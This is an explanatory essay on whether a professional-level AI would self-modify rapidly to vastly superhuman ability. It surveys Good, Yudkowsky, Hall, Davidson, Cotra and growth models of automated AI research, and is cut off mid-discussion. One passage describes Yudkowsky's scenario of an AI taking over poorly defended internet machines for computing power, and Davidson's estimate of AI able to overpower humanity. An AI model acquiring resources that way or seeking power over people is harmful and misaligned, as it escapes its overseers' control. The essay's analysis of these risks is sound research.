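# Would self-modification take AI quickly from professional human level to vastly superhuman?

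## What the question asks

Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether a machine about as capable as a person could improve itself until it was far more capable than anyone. Those who think this is possible disagree about how long it would take. From 2011 to 2013, Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the community blog LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed academics a short list of questions about risks from AI and published their replies. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) collects the final wording of the questions. In one, Kruel described an AI with "roughly professional human-level competence (or better, perhaps unevenly)" at general reasoning, which he took to include science, mathematics, engineering and programming. He asked how probable it was that such an AI would "self-modify its way up to vastly superhuman capabilities" within hours, within days, or in under five years.

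The replies ran from near-certainty to dismissal, and some of that spread probably comes from the wording. The question combines three claims: that AI gets far past people, that it gets there by changing itself, and that it does so before a deadline. Someone who expects human engineers to do most of the improving should give a low probability, and so should someone who expects the AI to do it all but to need ten years. Kruel asked about some of this separately, in questions on whether AI would ever overwhelmingly outperform people at academic research and how much harder it would be, "for humans and/or AIs", to build something substantially better than a human-level system.

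The deadlines are also unevenly spaced, with none between days and five years, so the answers don't distinguish a respondent who expects the transition to take four months from one who expects it to take four years. The whole question is conditional on professional-level AI existing and doesn't cover when anyone will build it.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The idea behind Kruel's question goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need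 ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity* (1993), along with Good's forecast that someone would more likely than not build the machine in the twentieth century, which did not happen.

Good's machine is already far beyond the cleverest human when it begins designing its successors, so it is easy to grant that it would design them well. That is roughly the level Kruel's AI reaches at the end. Kruel's AI starts out only as good as a working professional, and none of the many thousands of professionals already working in AI has set off an explosion alone. The passage also gives no timescale for the explosion. The later argument is mostly about the climb from professional level and how long it would take.

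### Models, weights, training and compute

Good also guessed that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry. No such machine exists yet, but today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing nodes loosely inspired by neurons. The connections between nodes vary in strength, and each strength is a number called a weight. A model is the network with its weights filled in.

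Training, not a programmer, sets the weights. The network predicts something, such as the next word in a text, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes two main stages. Pre-training runs the model through billions or trillions of examples to give it broad knowledge, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, often by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. Once training stops, the weights ordinarily stay fixed while people use the model, so solving a hard problem one day does not in itself make a chatbot better the next. Lasting improvement requires a further step, and much of the argument is about who or what would carry it out.

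Compute is the computing power used to train a model, run it and do experiments on it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, a large part of it for compute. When the model runs, each pass through the network (a forward pass) produces one token, a word or a piece of one. Developers usually wrap the model in a scaffold, a program that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A model with a scaffold that lets it pursue a goal over many steps is an agent.

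### Where human level lies

Kruel's early emails asked about a "human level AGI" (artificial general intelligence), and several recipients objected to the phrase. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, replied that it was vague, because a machine would no doubt be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others. A LessWrong reader suggested defining the level by activities such as programming, engineering and research, and allowing for uneven abilities, which almost exactly matches Kruel's later wording.

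AI systems are much better at some tasks than others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, whose evidence stops in December 2025, calls their abilities "jagged". In July 2025, models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score. Yet systems that year could fail to recover from one simple error in a long project, and none could do ordinary housework by controlling a robot. The weak spots change from year to year, but no single number can summarize such uneven abilities.

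One way to decide when AI has reached human level is to require that it have no gaps. Legg later told the Dwarkesh Podcast that no single test would show human-level AI had arrived, because the system would have to do a great many different things without a gap. Kruel's "perhaps unevenly" is more lenient. The choice of standard affects how long the takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level to vastly superhuman AI, appears to be. Suppose a machine passes people at mathematics, then at programming, then years later at planning a long experiment. By Legg's standard, it reaches human level only on that last date, when it may already be far above everyone at mathematics, so the takeoff will look short whatever caused it. By Kruel's standard, the machine can count as human-level earlier, which makes the takeoff longer.

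Others have dropped the phrase and defined thresholds by what the AI can replace. Cunningham (2026), in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, gathered several dozen such definitions. Among them are three milestones from the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, which apply to one field of work at a time:

- Adequacy is the point at which machines can just barely keep the field going with no humans in it.
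- Parity comes when taking away the AIs would slow the field more than taking away all the people.
- Supremacy comes when taking away the people would make the field more productive.

AI research could pass the first of these well before the last, and "about as good as a professional" might describe it at any point in between.

"Vastly superhuman" is also loosely defined. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers defined superintelligence as a system as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, sets a much lower bar for its "superintelligent AI researcher", which must be twice as far above the best human researcher as that person is above a company's median researcher.

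A usable reading of "vastly superhuman" is far beyond the best people, and beyond large expert organisations, in science, mathematics, engineering and programming. The definition includes organisations because a company can run thousands of copies of a professional-level model at once, and thousands of professionals already make up an organisation. If outperforming one person were enough, AI might qualify as vastly superhuman as soon as it reached professional level.

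### Four things that go by the name of self-modification

Self-modification, in the narrow sense, is any change an AI makes to its own weights, code or tools. The broad sense also includes building its successor. People sometimes use the word loosely for running more copies. These activities differ enough in cost and speed that they need to be considered separately.

An AI can change its own weights by training on what it has produced. For example, a model attempts ten thousand mathematics problems, a checking program marks the answers, and the training algorithm shifts the weights towards the reasoning that led to correct ones. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) defines such methods as those whose learning signal comes from the system's own activity, such as records of its attempts or its critiques of them. Under this definition, a method still qualifies if human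 engineers choose the problems, write the checker and start the training run.

An AI can also rewrite its own code, which in practice usually means its scaffold. The survey sorts these changes by whether the agent alters its prompts, memory, tools or whole scaffold. For example, a coding agent might keep trying the same failed repair because it has no record of the earlier attempt. It could edit its scaffold to keep a log and add an instruction to read the log before each repair. It would then work better with the same weights. An edit like this can take minutes and cost almost nothing.

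Doing the research for a successor is different again, because the AI that does the work stays the same and the improvement appears in another model. The clearest current case is at the AI company Anthropic, where the model Claude writes more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, as Fortune (2026) reported in June, while people still direct the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the trend could lead to a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy, but adds, "We are not there yet". Whether this counts as self-modification is partly a matter of taste. A strict reader of Kruel's question could say that no AI has modified itself if Claude helps to build a better Claude. But if each model builds a better one, the effect on everyone else is much the same as if a single model kept improving itself.

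Running more copies, or running them faster, changes nothing inside the model. It matters because training a model takes so much more compute than running it. Tom Davidson (2023), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, worked through the sums for GPT-4, then the leading model of the company OpenAI:

- Training took an estimated 3 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Over an assumed four months, that is about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations a second.
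- One forward pass takes about 10¹² operations, so the same computing power could do about 3 million passes a second.
- At ten tokens a second for each task, that is enough for about 300,000 tasks at once.

The chips did not have the memory for 300,000 separate sets of weights, but one set can serve many tasks. A company could also run a tenth as many copies, each thinking ten times as fast. So a company that finishes training a professional-level model gets a very large professional workforce almost at once. Davidson set a demanding standard for "professional". Each forward pass had to be worth a tenth of a second of a human expert's thought, and a larger number of weaker models that reached the same result by working longer would not count.

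These activities take very different amounts of time. An agent can edit its scaffold, or a company can start more copies, within the hours or days specified in Kruel's question. A successor that needs a new pre-training run cannot arrive that soon as long as pre-training takes weeks or months. Anyone who gives a high probability to "hours" is therefore assuming that the gains would come from scaffold changes, more copies, quick adjustments to existing weights, or a training method nobody has found yet.

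Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement also makes the system better at finding the next one. The coding agent with the log may not qualify, because getting better at repairing programs may not make it better at redesigning agents. An intelligence explosion is a period in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate. Usage of "recursive self-improvement" also varies, so two people can agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about whether it has begun there. Anthropic reserves the term for an AI that designs its successor with full autonomy. Cunningham records that Jack Clark, one of the company's co-founders, calls this the "maximalist" version and separates it from a "prosaic" one, in which the AI companies' own productivity speeds up and the gains compound.

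### Fast and sudden are different things

"Fast" and "slow" describe how long takeoff takes. People often confuse this with whether progress is smooth or comes in jumps. If some measure of ability doubles every month, it grows about 4,000-fold in a year without any jumps. A slow takeoff can also include a jump, for example if a new method brings two years' worth of progress overnight and the old pace then resumes for a decade.

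Davidson wrote his post partly to distinguish whether AI progress is continuous from how fast it is. The blogger Scott Alexander had found it reassuring that recent progress was steady, with each GPT model somewhat better than the last. He contrasted this with the worry that AI might jump from an IQ of 90 to one of 1,000 with little or no time at 200. Davidson agreed that progress had been continuous and expected it to stay so, but he still expected the last stretch to be very fast.

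Davidson reasoned from the number of copies a company could run. He imagined a model two generations after GPT-4, where each generation has ten times as many parameters (roughly, weights) and ten times as much training data. Training compute then rises a hundredfold per generation while the compute needed for a forward pass rises only tenfold, so the number of tasks the company can run at once grows tenfold each time, to tens of millions. If that model were as good at AI research as the average OpenAI researcher, the company's research workforce would grow from hundreds to tens of millions. Davidson's best guess was that AI would then take less than a year to go from expert level to being able to overpower humanity easily. He expected weaker models to have sped up progress before that point, so progress would keep accelerating without a sudden jump. The inference from a huge workforce to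 huge progress is contestable, since researchers also need chips and time for their experiments, but the steadiness of past progress is not evidence against it.

The labels "slow" and "fast" can mislead. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave the most exact definition of a "slow takeoff", as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Otherwise, the takeoff is fast. The economist Robin Hanson put the doubling time of world output at about 15 years in 2008, so even Christiano's slow takeoff has the economy doubling in roughly a quarter of the usual time, with faster growth possibly close behind. AI inside a laboratory could also improve a great deal before it affected economic output, which is what Christiano's definition measures. A takeoff could be slow by his definition and still fit within Kruel's five years.

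## The argument that an AI at professional level would already be improving itself

Kruel's question starts with an AI at professional level and asks how long it would take to get far beyond it. One line of argument holds that the AI would hardly pause there, because whatever process had carried it up to that level would carry it on. The pieces of this argument are scattered over two decades of essays, blog posts and comments, many of them by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). Put together, they make four premises:

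1. People cannot build professional-level general reasoning directly, so an AI has to get there largely by improving itself.
2. When an AI reaches professional level, a productive process of self-improvement is therefore already running.
3. Nothing about human level in particular slows that process down.
4. At the pace the process has reached by then, the distance to vastly superhuman ability is short.

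If all four premises are true, professional-level AI soon becomes vastly superhuman, and self-modification is the cause. It isn't clear that anyone has defended all of them together. Tim Tyler, a frequent commenter on LessWrong, doubted that anyone had when he read Kruel's question. He pointed out that Yudkowsky had predicted a fast rise only "at some point" in the development of AI, without tying it to professional level. But each premise has had defenders, and each could be true or false independently of the others.

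### Where the premises come from

The oldest part of the argument is the idea that nobody could write a mind by hand. In *Self-improving AI* (2007), the computer scientist J. Storrs Hall traced it to Alan Turing, who estimated in 1950 that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day. At that rate, sixty people might finish an intelligent program in fifty years if they discarded nothing. Turing suggested instead writing a program that imitated a child's mind and then educating it. Hall estimated that bringing up the child machine would take less than 1% of the effort of programming the adult directly.

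Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002) contains the fullest statement of the rest of this argument. He proposed a "seed AI", an AI designed to understand, modify and recursively improve itself, and described how the work would pass from its programmers to the AI. At first the AI can do no more than an optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster without changing what they do. Then it learns to improve a handful of its own components, while the programmers still make nearly all the progress. Later it does a significant part of the work, though the programmers still supply the creative ideas. After that, it makes the same kinds of improvement as the programmers, but less well. Yudkowsky noted that the obvious next stages are for the AI to match the programmers and then surpass them.

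Once the AI has improved one of its own components, that component is partly the AI's own work. If anyone then makes the AI cleverer, it may be able to improve the component again. This continues only if each round of improvements reveals enough new ones for the next round. Yudkowsky compared it to dominoes, where the effect of tipping the first depends on how the others are placed. He thought human culture was a poor guide to the result because, although knowledge makes it easier to gain more knowledge, human brains have stayed much the same.

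The paper also contains the classic argument that human-level intelligence is nothing special. People are the first hominids clever enough to wonder about intelligence, so there is no reason to think they are at a natural limit. An AI would reach human level and stay there only if every route to further improvement closed at exactly that level. Yudkowsky thought this was too much of a coincidence. He could imagine AI staying well below or well above human level for a long time, but not at it.

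Yudkowsky's 2002 position, though, was more cautious than the four premises on two points. He denied that self-improvement was an easy way to get general intelligence. People would first have to build a mind that was general, though weak, and their work would dominate the early stages. He also wrote that we have "no idea how fast progress will occur" once an AI can keep improving without its programmers, which leaves the last premise unsupported.

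By 2008 he was more confident about speed. In *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a blog post of 1 December that year, he argued that when a process capable of improving other processes is turned on itself, it should either flatline or "FOOM", his word for an extremely rapid rise. The AI would improve at anything like a human pace only if returns diminished at exactly the right rate, which he considered very unlikely.

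In a follow-up post the next day, Yudkowsky gave further reasons to expect jumps. An AI that needed fifty years to make the changes it already had in mind might take over badly defended machines on the internet and gain thousands of times more computing power. He also expected a jump once an AI could do AI theory the way researchers do, so that it could rewrite the field's standard textbook as well as its own code. He guessed, with little confidence, that this ability would arrive at about the time the AI's design approached human level. That is the closest he came to saying that a professional-level AI would already be improving itself, though he allowed that the cascade might have begun earlier.

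The choice between flatlining and FOOM leaves open how fast an AI would improve. As one commenter pointed out, if an AI improves at a rate proportional to its current ability, that ability grows exponentially whether it doubles every hour or every ten years. Yudkowsky answered that human timescales are a narrow band in the range of possible speeds, so an AI is likely to improve either faster or slower than that. Another commenter replied that an AI would start out tied to human timescales, because people do the early work on it, build its hardware and run the economy it depends on. This seems right for at least the early stages, and it removes much of the reason to think improvement at that pace is improbable.

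### People built it, with growing help

People developed AI by writing a learning procedure, gathering data, buying chips and letting training set the weights. The premise that an AI must largely build itself overlooks this route, because it assumes the only alternative is for people to write a mind by hand. Turing was right that nobody would write the whole thing, and the method people used is closer to his child machine than to a seed AI. The models that reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 did so without redesigning themselves. As Scientific American observed of systems of this kind, people set the goals, designed the experiments and decided which changes counted as progress.

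In *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* (June 2022), Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of MIRI conceded most of this. They recalled that in 2003 deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) didn't work, and nothing else worked very well either. It was reasonable to guess that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could make progress. With that understanding, researchers could then build a small, clean AI and leave the rest of the work to it. Instead, they found brute-force methods that worked without much understanding. Soares and Bensinger thought the big update of the previous ten years was that people might "fumble their way" to very powerful general AI before it had done much self-improvement.

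They added that talk of recursive self-improvement had mainly served to show that AI could far exceed people, when most critics denied it. A reader disputed that account, pointing out that the Singularity Institute had intended to build a seed AI. The reader has a point, but the dispute is about what people at the institute believed, and both sides agree that events turned out differently.

A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend, because AI now does a good deal of the work of building AI. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reported that engineers and researchers were handing over larger pieces of their work, and that these pieces grew more complex and more important as the models improved. Earlier models therefore help to build new ones. How much they have contributed by the time a model reaches "professional level" depends on how that level is defined. AI reached it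 in many individual skills while people still did nearly all the research. An AI at professional level in every skill would come later, after earlier models had contributed more, and someone might fairly say that AI had largely built it.

In the original argument, the AI's arrival at professional level proves that a productive process of self-improvement is already running, because nothing else could have got it there. If people got it there, its arrival proves only that the combination of researchers, chips, data and AI assistance works. That combination is also still running, and there is no reason for it to stop at human level. But it progresses only as fast as AI research as a whole, and someone who expects AI to do much better alone needs separate evidence.

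For decades, learning programs started well and then stalled. Hall described the dictum that AI researchers drew from this experience, which they called the "bootstrap fallacy": no machine can go on improving itself without limit. The programs that came closest were AM and Eurisko, both by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat. Eurisko could even modify its own rules of thumb, but both programs eventually stopped making progress. Hall didn't accept the dictum as a general law, because it generalised from systems well below human ability, but these programs do show that a self-improvement process can run without staying productive for long.

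### Does training on one's own attempts count?

A broader definition of self-improvement could rescue the premise that AI must improve itself. The main candidate for inclusion is reinforcement learning, the method in the earlier example of a model that attempts ten thousand mathematics problems and learns from the answers a checker marks correct. It has become a large part of how models get good at mathematics and programming.

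Writers define self-improvement differently. A definition based on the source of the learning signal includes reinforcement learning, because the signal comes from the model's own attempts. The essay *AI self-improvement is possible* excludes direct reinforcement learning from its definition. A LessWrong post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates an "easy" sense, in which AIs replace human researchers and build better AI, from a "hard" sense, in which an AI changes more about itself than the values of its weights. It might, for example, swap one kind of network layer for another while keeping all its memories and goals. According to the post, it would not be surprising if neural networks could never do this. Reinforcement learning changes only the values of the weights, so it is not self-improvement in the hard sense.

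A distinction from Yudkowsky's 2002 paper is more useful here than any of these definitions. He called a process weakly self-improving when a constant force works on a growing store of material, as constant human brains work on a growing stock of knowledge, and strongly self-improving when the improvements make the force itself better. A reinforcement learning run looks weakly self-improving, because engineers chose the algorithm that adjusts the weights and it stays the same throughout the run.

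Improvement does feed back into training to some extent, however, because a better model can learn from problems that were useless to it before. If a model never solves a hard problem, it earns no reward and learns nothing from it. Once it succeeds one time in fifty, the algorithm can reinforce that success. This feedback lasts until the model can solve every problem in the set, or until the problems are of a kind that no checker can mark. Then somebody has to supply new problems or a new way of marking.

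AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself and became stronger than any person. Soares and Bensinger cite it as confirmation that AI can far surpass people. But this practice made AlphaZero no better at designing game-playing programs, so getting better at the games did not make improvements outside them easier to find.

Reinforcement learning can reasonably count as self-modification in a loose sense, though it is seldom recursive. By that definition, AI can be said to have reached professional level partly by improving itself. But the "productive process" running at that point is a training run, with a fixed algorithm and a supply of problems that will eventually run out. A looser definition therefore makes the premise easier to satisfy but supports weaker conclusions.

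### Why human level might matter, and how far there is to go

Yudkowsky's coincidence argument works best for a seed AI, whose abilities would depend little on human ones. Today's models, by contrast, learn much of what they can do by predicting text that people wrote, and a perfect imitation of a professional's writing is still only professional writing. If training consisted only of imitation, progress might well slow down around the level of the best authors, and this would not be a coincidence. Reinforcement learning removes that limit wherever a program can check the answers, since a proof is correct whether or not any person has found it before. The limit is more likely to remain in work that only people can judge, such as deciding which research question is worth a year's effort.

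William Uther, an AI researcher who answered Kruel, raised the more radical doubt that people may be close to the best possible problem solvers for the resources they use, in which case massively superhuman ability across every field may not be possible. Even if people are that efficient, this would be only weak evidence against such ability. An AI can use far more resources than a brain, and nobody has found a reason to think that more resources stop helping beyond the amount a brain uses.

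The usual reasons for thinking the remaining distance is short are indirect. AISafety.info, a website of introductions to AI safety, lists several: the human range may be a small part of the range of possible intelligence, investment should grow as the goal gets closer, new methods sometimes bring sudden leaps, and AI will contribute more and more to its own progress. The site concludes only that even the gradual scenarios under discussion take years, not centuries. Kruel's five-year deadline falls somewhere in the middle of that range.

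Nobody knows how far vastly superhuman AI is from professional level, so it helps to calculate how fast progress would have to be to meet each deadline. The research speed-up is how many times faster AI progresses with AI help than without it. Suppose people would take ten years to get from professional level to vastly superhuman AI without that help.

| Time allowed | Average speed-up needed for a 10-year distance | For a 100-year distance |
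|---|---|---|
| Five years | 2 | 20 |
| One year | 10 | 100 |
| One week | about 520 | about 5,200 |
| One day | about 3,650 | about 36,500 |

If the distance is ten years, the first row requires only a small speed-up, while the last two rows require one that no research field has come near. So someone can accept mild forms of all four premises, expect the passage within five years, and still give "days" a probability close to zero. The phrase "already improving itself" also leaves out the size of the speed-up. It applies when the AI arrives whether the process doubles the pace of research or multiplies it by a thousand.

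### Professionals already exist

Tyler had a simpler objection. The world already has plenty of people with professional-level competence, and everyone can see how fast progress goes. In his words, "it just isn't that fast." This is hard to answer if there is only a single AI that thinks at human speed, because one more competent researcher in a field of many thousands changes very little.

The replies rely on ways in which an AI differs from one more human researcher. A company that has trained a model can run as many copies as its computers will hold, which Davidson estimates at hundreds of thousands for GPT-4. By contrast, a new human expert takes more than twenty years to raise and educate.

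An AI may also think faster than a person. Hall, who was sceptical of a rapid takeoff, calculated that ten years of hardware progress would let the same human-level program run 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes. This calculation assumes that computing power per dollar doubles every year. If it doubles every eighteen months, as Yudkowsky assumed, the program would run about 100 times as fast after ten years and could still do a year's work in less than four days.

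The last difference is that developers can edit an AI. People have progressed enormously by passing on knowledge and tools, but LessWrong's encyclopedia entry on *recursive self improvement* doesn't count this as recursive, because nobody has modified the brains that make the discoveries. Yudkowsky thought changes to the mind were worth far more than extra minds, and remarked that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

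This is currently the weakest of the replies. A model's weights are a huge set of numbers that neither its developers nor the model can read like a program. According to the Alignment Forum's version of the entry on *recursive self improvement*, neural networks would have a harder time improving themselves than a purpose-built seed AI. Developers can train a model again with more compute, better data or a better algorithm. This is a slow and crude way to edit a model, but a university has no equivalent way to change its staff.

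Tyler's objection holds for one extra professional, but together these replies concern a workforce of hundreds of thousands that might run at many times human speed and could be retrained, which has no human precedent. The objection still has some force, because research has never sped up in direct proportion to the number of researchers, and experiments take time no matter who runs them.

Uther put a related puzzle to Kruel as a Socratic question: does a research lab of fifty people have above-human intelligence? If it doesn't, he couldn't see why an AI ever would. If it does, labs should have been designing cleverer labs for a long time, until one far surpassed the rest. He asked why no such "research lab singularity" has happened.

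The most likely answer is that a lab's discoveries rarely make its own members smarter. A physics group's work may give it better instruments and theories, but the group can't copy its best physicist, and the next generation of physicists takes decades to arrive. AI companies are the exception, because their product can do some of the lab's own work. Uther added in passing that perhaps we are already in the middle of a research lab singularity. That description fits an AI company in 2026 better than it fit any lab when he wrote it. He also thought that machines smarter than people would make progress faster than people do, though not massively faster in the short term, a claim that measurements of the speed-up can test.

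Hall compared the lone AI with the whole research community. No single person improves without limit, because people settle into habits of thought, and even a very long-lived genius might get stuck with a wrong idea. The scientific community doesn't seem to have this problem, because its members have different biases and somebody eventually tries the right idea. Hall concluded that self-improvement could compound without limit only once human-level AIs had reached the standard of research scientists and formed a community. He expected this to make any takeoff slower than people had imagined.

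Copying a human-level AI could produce a large community, but probably one without much of the variety that made the community powerful in Hall's account. Hall told Kruel a few years later that one could make 20,000 copies of such an AI and organise them like Google or Apple, and that the difficulty was economic. But copies of one model have the same training and probably many of the same blind spots. Different instructions, or several models from different developers, would restore some of the variety, though nobody knows how much is enough.

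Another of Hall's reasons for calm has held up less well. In 2007 he judged automatic programming to be among the most poorly developed parts of AI, and predicted that the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers." But programming was one of the first professional skills AI acquired, so AI is being used to develop AI earlier than he expected.

### No day on which AI takes over

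Tyler, Uther and Hall all took up a picture that goes back to Good, in which the AI arrives first and begins its research afterwards. Ajeya Cotra argued on the blog Planned Obsolescence, when GPT-4 was new, that this picture is too all-or-nothing. In the usual telling, humans do all the AI research until they build a superintelligence, which then does all of it, and progress leaps ahead. But researchers Cotra knew at the time were already giving simple tasks to language models, and one had put off coding for six hours because ChatGPT was down.

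In her version, the current models make the next generation a little easier to build. That generation can handle harder tasks, so researchers hand over more of the work, and the generation after that is even easier to build. If the loop meets no fundamental obstacle, AI eventually does all the research, but people hand it over gradually rather than in one step.

Events since then look like the early part of this. Clark's report of ever larger handovers is one sign. *RSI Is the New AGI*, a 2026 article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes OpenAI as seeing "early signs" of recursive self-improvement in its current systems. The article also reports that many observers saw a large gap between coding agents, which work for engineers who direct and judge the whole effort, and agents that run the effort themselves.

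Cotra's point supports the view that AI progress will speed up before AI matches human researchers. She concluded that people should expect AI to reach milestones sooner, and pass them faster, than they would if they pictured humans doing all the research. An AI that reaches professional level will do so in a field that is already moving faster than it used to, which is much of what the four-premise argument was meant to show.

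Earlier AI assistance weakens the case for a sudden jump when AI reaches professional level. If that assistance has already tripled the pace of research, any speedup from replacing the last human researchers starts from the tripled pace, not the original one. People using AI will also have already made many of the easy improvements that, in Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI finds when it first examines its own code.

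Paul Christiano pressed the same point against Soares in 2022. Yudkowsky had compared a self-improving AI to a pile of uranium, which does little until it is large enough for each fission to trigger more than one other. Christiano thought AI research would pass that threshold uneventfully, well before takeoff, while AI was still slow at improving AI compared with people. After that he expected acceleration over years. He noted that coding models had learned to program much as people do. Yudkowsky had expected an AI to have a special sense for code, much as people have sight for painting, and to beat human programmers while it was still behind them in general intelligence. Soares wasn't persuaded that the path would be smooth. He thought humans had crossed some threshold that chimpanzees hadn't, without any gradual handover, and that AI might cross a similar one.

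Even if AI takes over research gradually, the pace of research can rise sharply near the end. Suppose AI does its share of the work instantly and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then runs twice as fast when AI does half the work, ten times as fast at 90%, and a hundred times as fast at 99%. The last few percent of the handover bring most of the speed-up, even if the handover goes at a steady rate. Real research won't follow this calculation exactly, since AI work takes time and needs chips, but the lack of a clean switch from people to AI doesn't rule out a very fast final year. Cotra left open how much of the acceleration would come before AI could do all the research and how much after.

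### How good the AI has to be

All of this assumes that an AI must be about as good as a professional researcher before it can keep improving itself without people. After OpenAI released o1, a 2024 model that reasons at length before it answers, the LessWrong writer Vladimir Nesov suggested that an AI might need only the ability of a competent engineer to build a superintelligence alone. It could scale up a reasonably efficient design and refine it by experiment. He argued that evolution produced human minds without understanding anything, that parents don't need to be AI researchers to have a child, and that recent progress in AI had depended more on scale than on deep insight. An AI might therefore start improving itself with far less conceptual ability than a great mathematician, and gain that ability later from the designs it found by experiment.

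Other LessWrong users objected. One thought frontier AI research was among the hardest work people do, so AI would take over ordinary software jobs first. Another pointed out that an improvement can apply to itself repeatedly and still have a limit. For example, an AI engineer might make training ten times cheaper by careful tuning and then have nothing left to tune. Nesov's argument works only if refinements keep making new ones possible, or if greater scale provides the remaining gains. He presented it more as a possibility than as a forecast.

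If Nesov is right, the conclusion that a professional-level AI would already be improving itself no longer depends on the failed premise that people could not build one. Self-improvement could start below professional level, with an AI that was good at engineering and mediocre at science. But it would start slowly, because the AI engineer he describes works by trial and error. He imagined it working on successors to systems whose training would draw first one gigawatt and then 35, roughly the output of 35 large nuclear reactors. The AI might well pass professional level with self-improvement well under way, but it would still have to wait for new power stations to be built.

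## Growth models of AI that does AI research

When AI does AI research, each improvement makes the AI better at research but also uses up one of the easier ideas, so the next improvement takes more work to find. Progress accelerates only if the AI's research ability grows faster than the work needed for each new improvement. Researchers use growth models to quantify both effects and compare them with the historical record.

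In 1985 Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, modelled the progress of AI that does AI research as hyperbolic growth. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the total reaches infinity on a definite date. Exponential growth, in which every doubling takes the same time, never reaches infinity, however short that time is.

Chalmers's 2010 paper relied on a "proportionality thesis", which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. A machine 10% better than its designer could then design one at least 10% better than itself. The thesis does not specify how long each generation takes to build. If each took twice as long as the last, progress would slow down even if the thesis were true.

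In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky asked about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking a mind gains when it uses its thinking to improve itself. He had earlier framed the question as a choice between flatlining and FOOM, but now it was about a quantity, which evidence could bear on. A year later, the philosopher Nick Bostrom expressed the same idea as a ratio in *Superintelligence*. AI improves at a rate equal to "optimization power", the quality-weighted effort that goes into improving it, divided by "recalcitrance", the effort that the next unit of improvement takes. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad describes one of Bostrom's examples, in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Such numbers depend entirely on how optimization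 power and recalcitrance change as the AI improves, which Bostrom's ratio doesn't specify.

### The standard model

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives the simplest complete version, a toy model with a fixed number of chips. One AI writes one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two AIs.

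Suppose the next doubling of efficiency takes six papers and the one after that takes eighteen. Two AIs need three months to write six papers, and four AIs need four and a half months to write eighteen. The workforce keeps growing, but each doubling takes longer than the last. Eth and Davidson call this a fizzle. Now suppose the next doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the one before. Counting the first, the doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on, and efficiency becomes infinite after eight months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But each doubling of efficiency also doubles the workforce, so doublings speed up if each takes less than twice as much research as the last, and slow down if each takes more.

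Most recent models express this with an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 for the productivity of whole economies. Let S be the level of software, meaning how much useful work AI does with a given amount of computing power, and let R be research effort. Then:

growth rate of S = k · Rᵃ · S⁻ᵇ

The constant k sets the overall pace. The exponent *a* determines how much extra research effort helps. Doubling the pace of progress takes twice as many researchers if *a* is 1, and four times as many if *a* is 0.5. The exponent *b* determines how quickly ideas get harder to find. If *b* is 1, each doubling of S halves the pace for the same number of researchers.

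With human researchers, R grows for reasons that have little to do with S, such as hiring. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, R depends on S, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Setting R proportional to S, and absorbing the constant into k, gives:

growth rate of S = k · Sᵃ⁻ᵇ

The returns to research, r, is the ratio *a*/*b*. If r is above 1, the growth rate rises as S rises, and progress accelerates. If r equals 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, progress slows down.

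Researchers can also try to measure this ratio before AI does all the research. When research effort grows at a steady rate, software growth settles at the rate where the extra effort exactly cancels the extra difficulty. At that point *a* times the growth rate of R equals *b* times the growth rate of S, so software grows r times as fast as research effort. Equivalently, software doubles r times whenever cumulative research effort doubles.

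This example covers ten doublings of S, about a thousandfold improvement. It assumes that the first doubling takes six months and, to keep the arithmetic simple, that the growth rate changes only after each doubling.

| a − b | r, if a = 1 | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings | All ten, if research starts 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.7 months | 35 months | 3.5 months |
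| 0 | 1 | 6 months | 60 months | 6 months |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 21 months | 121 months | 12 months |

In the first row, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before. If this pattern held for every doubling, infinitely many would fit into about 46 months. In the last row, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before.

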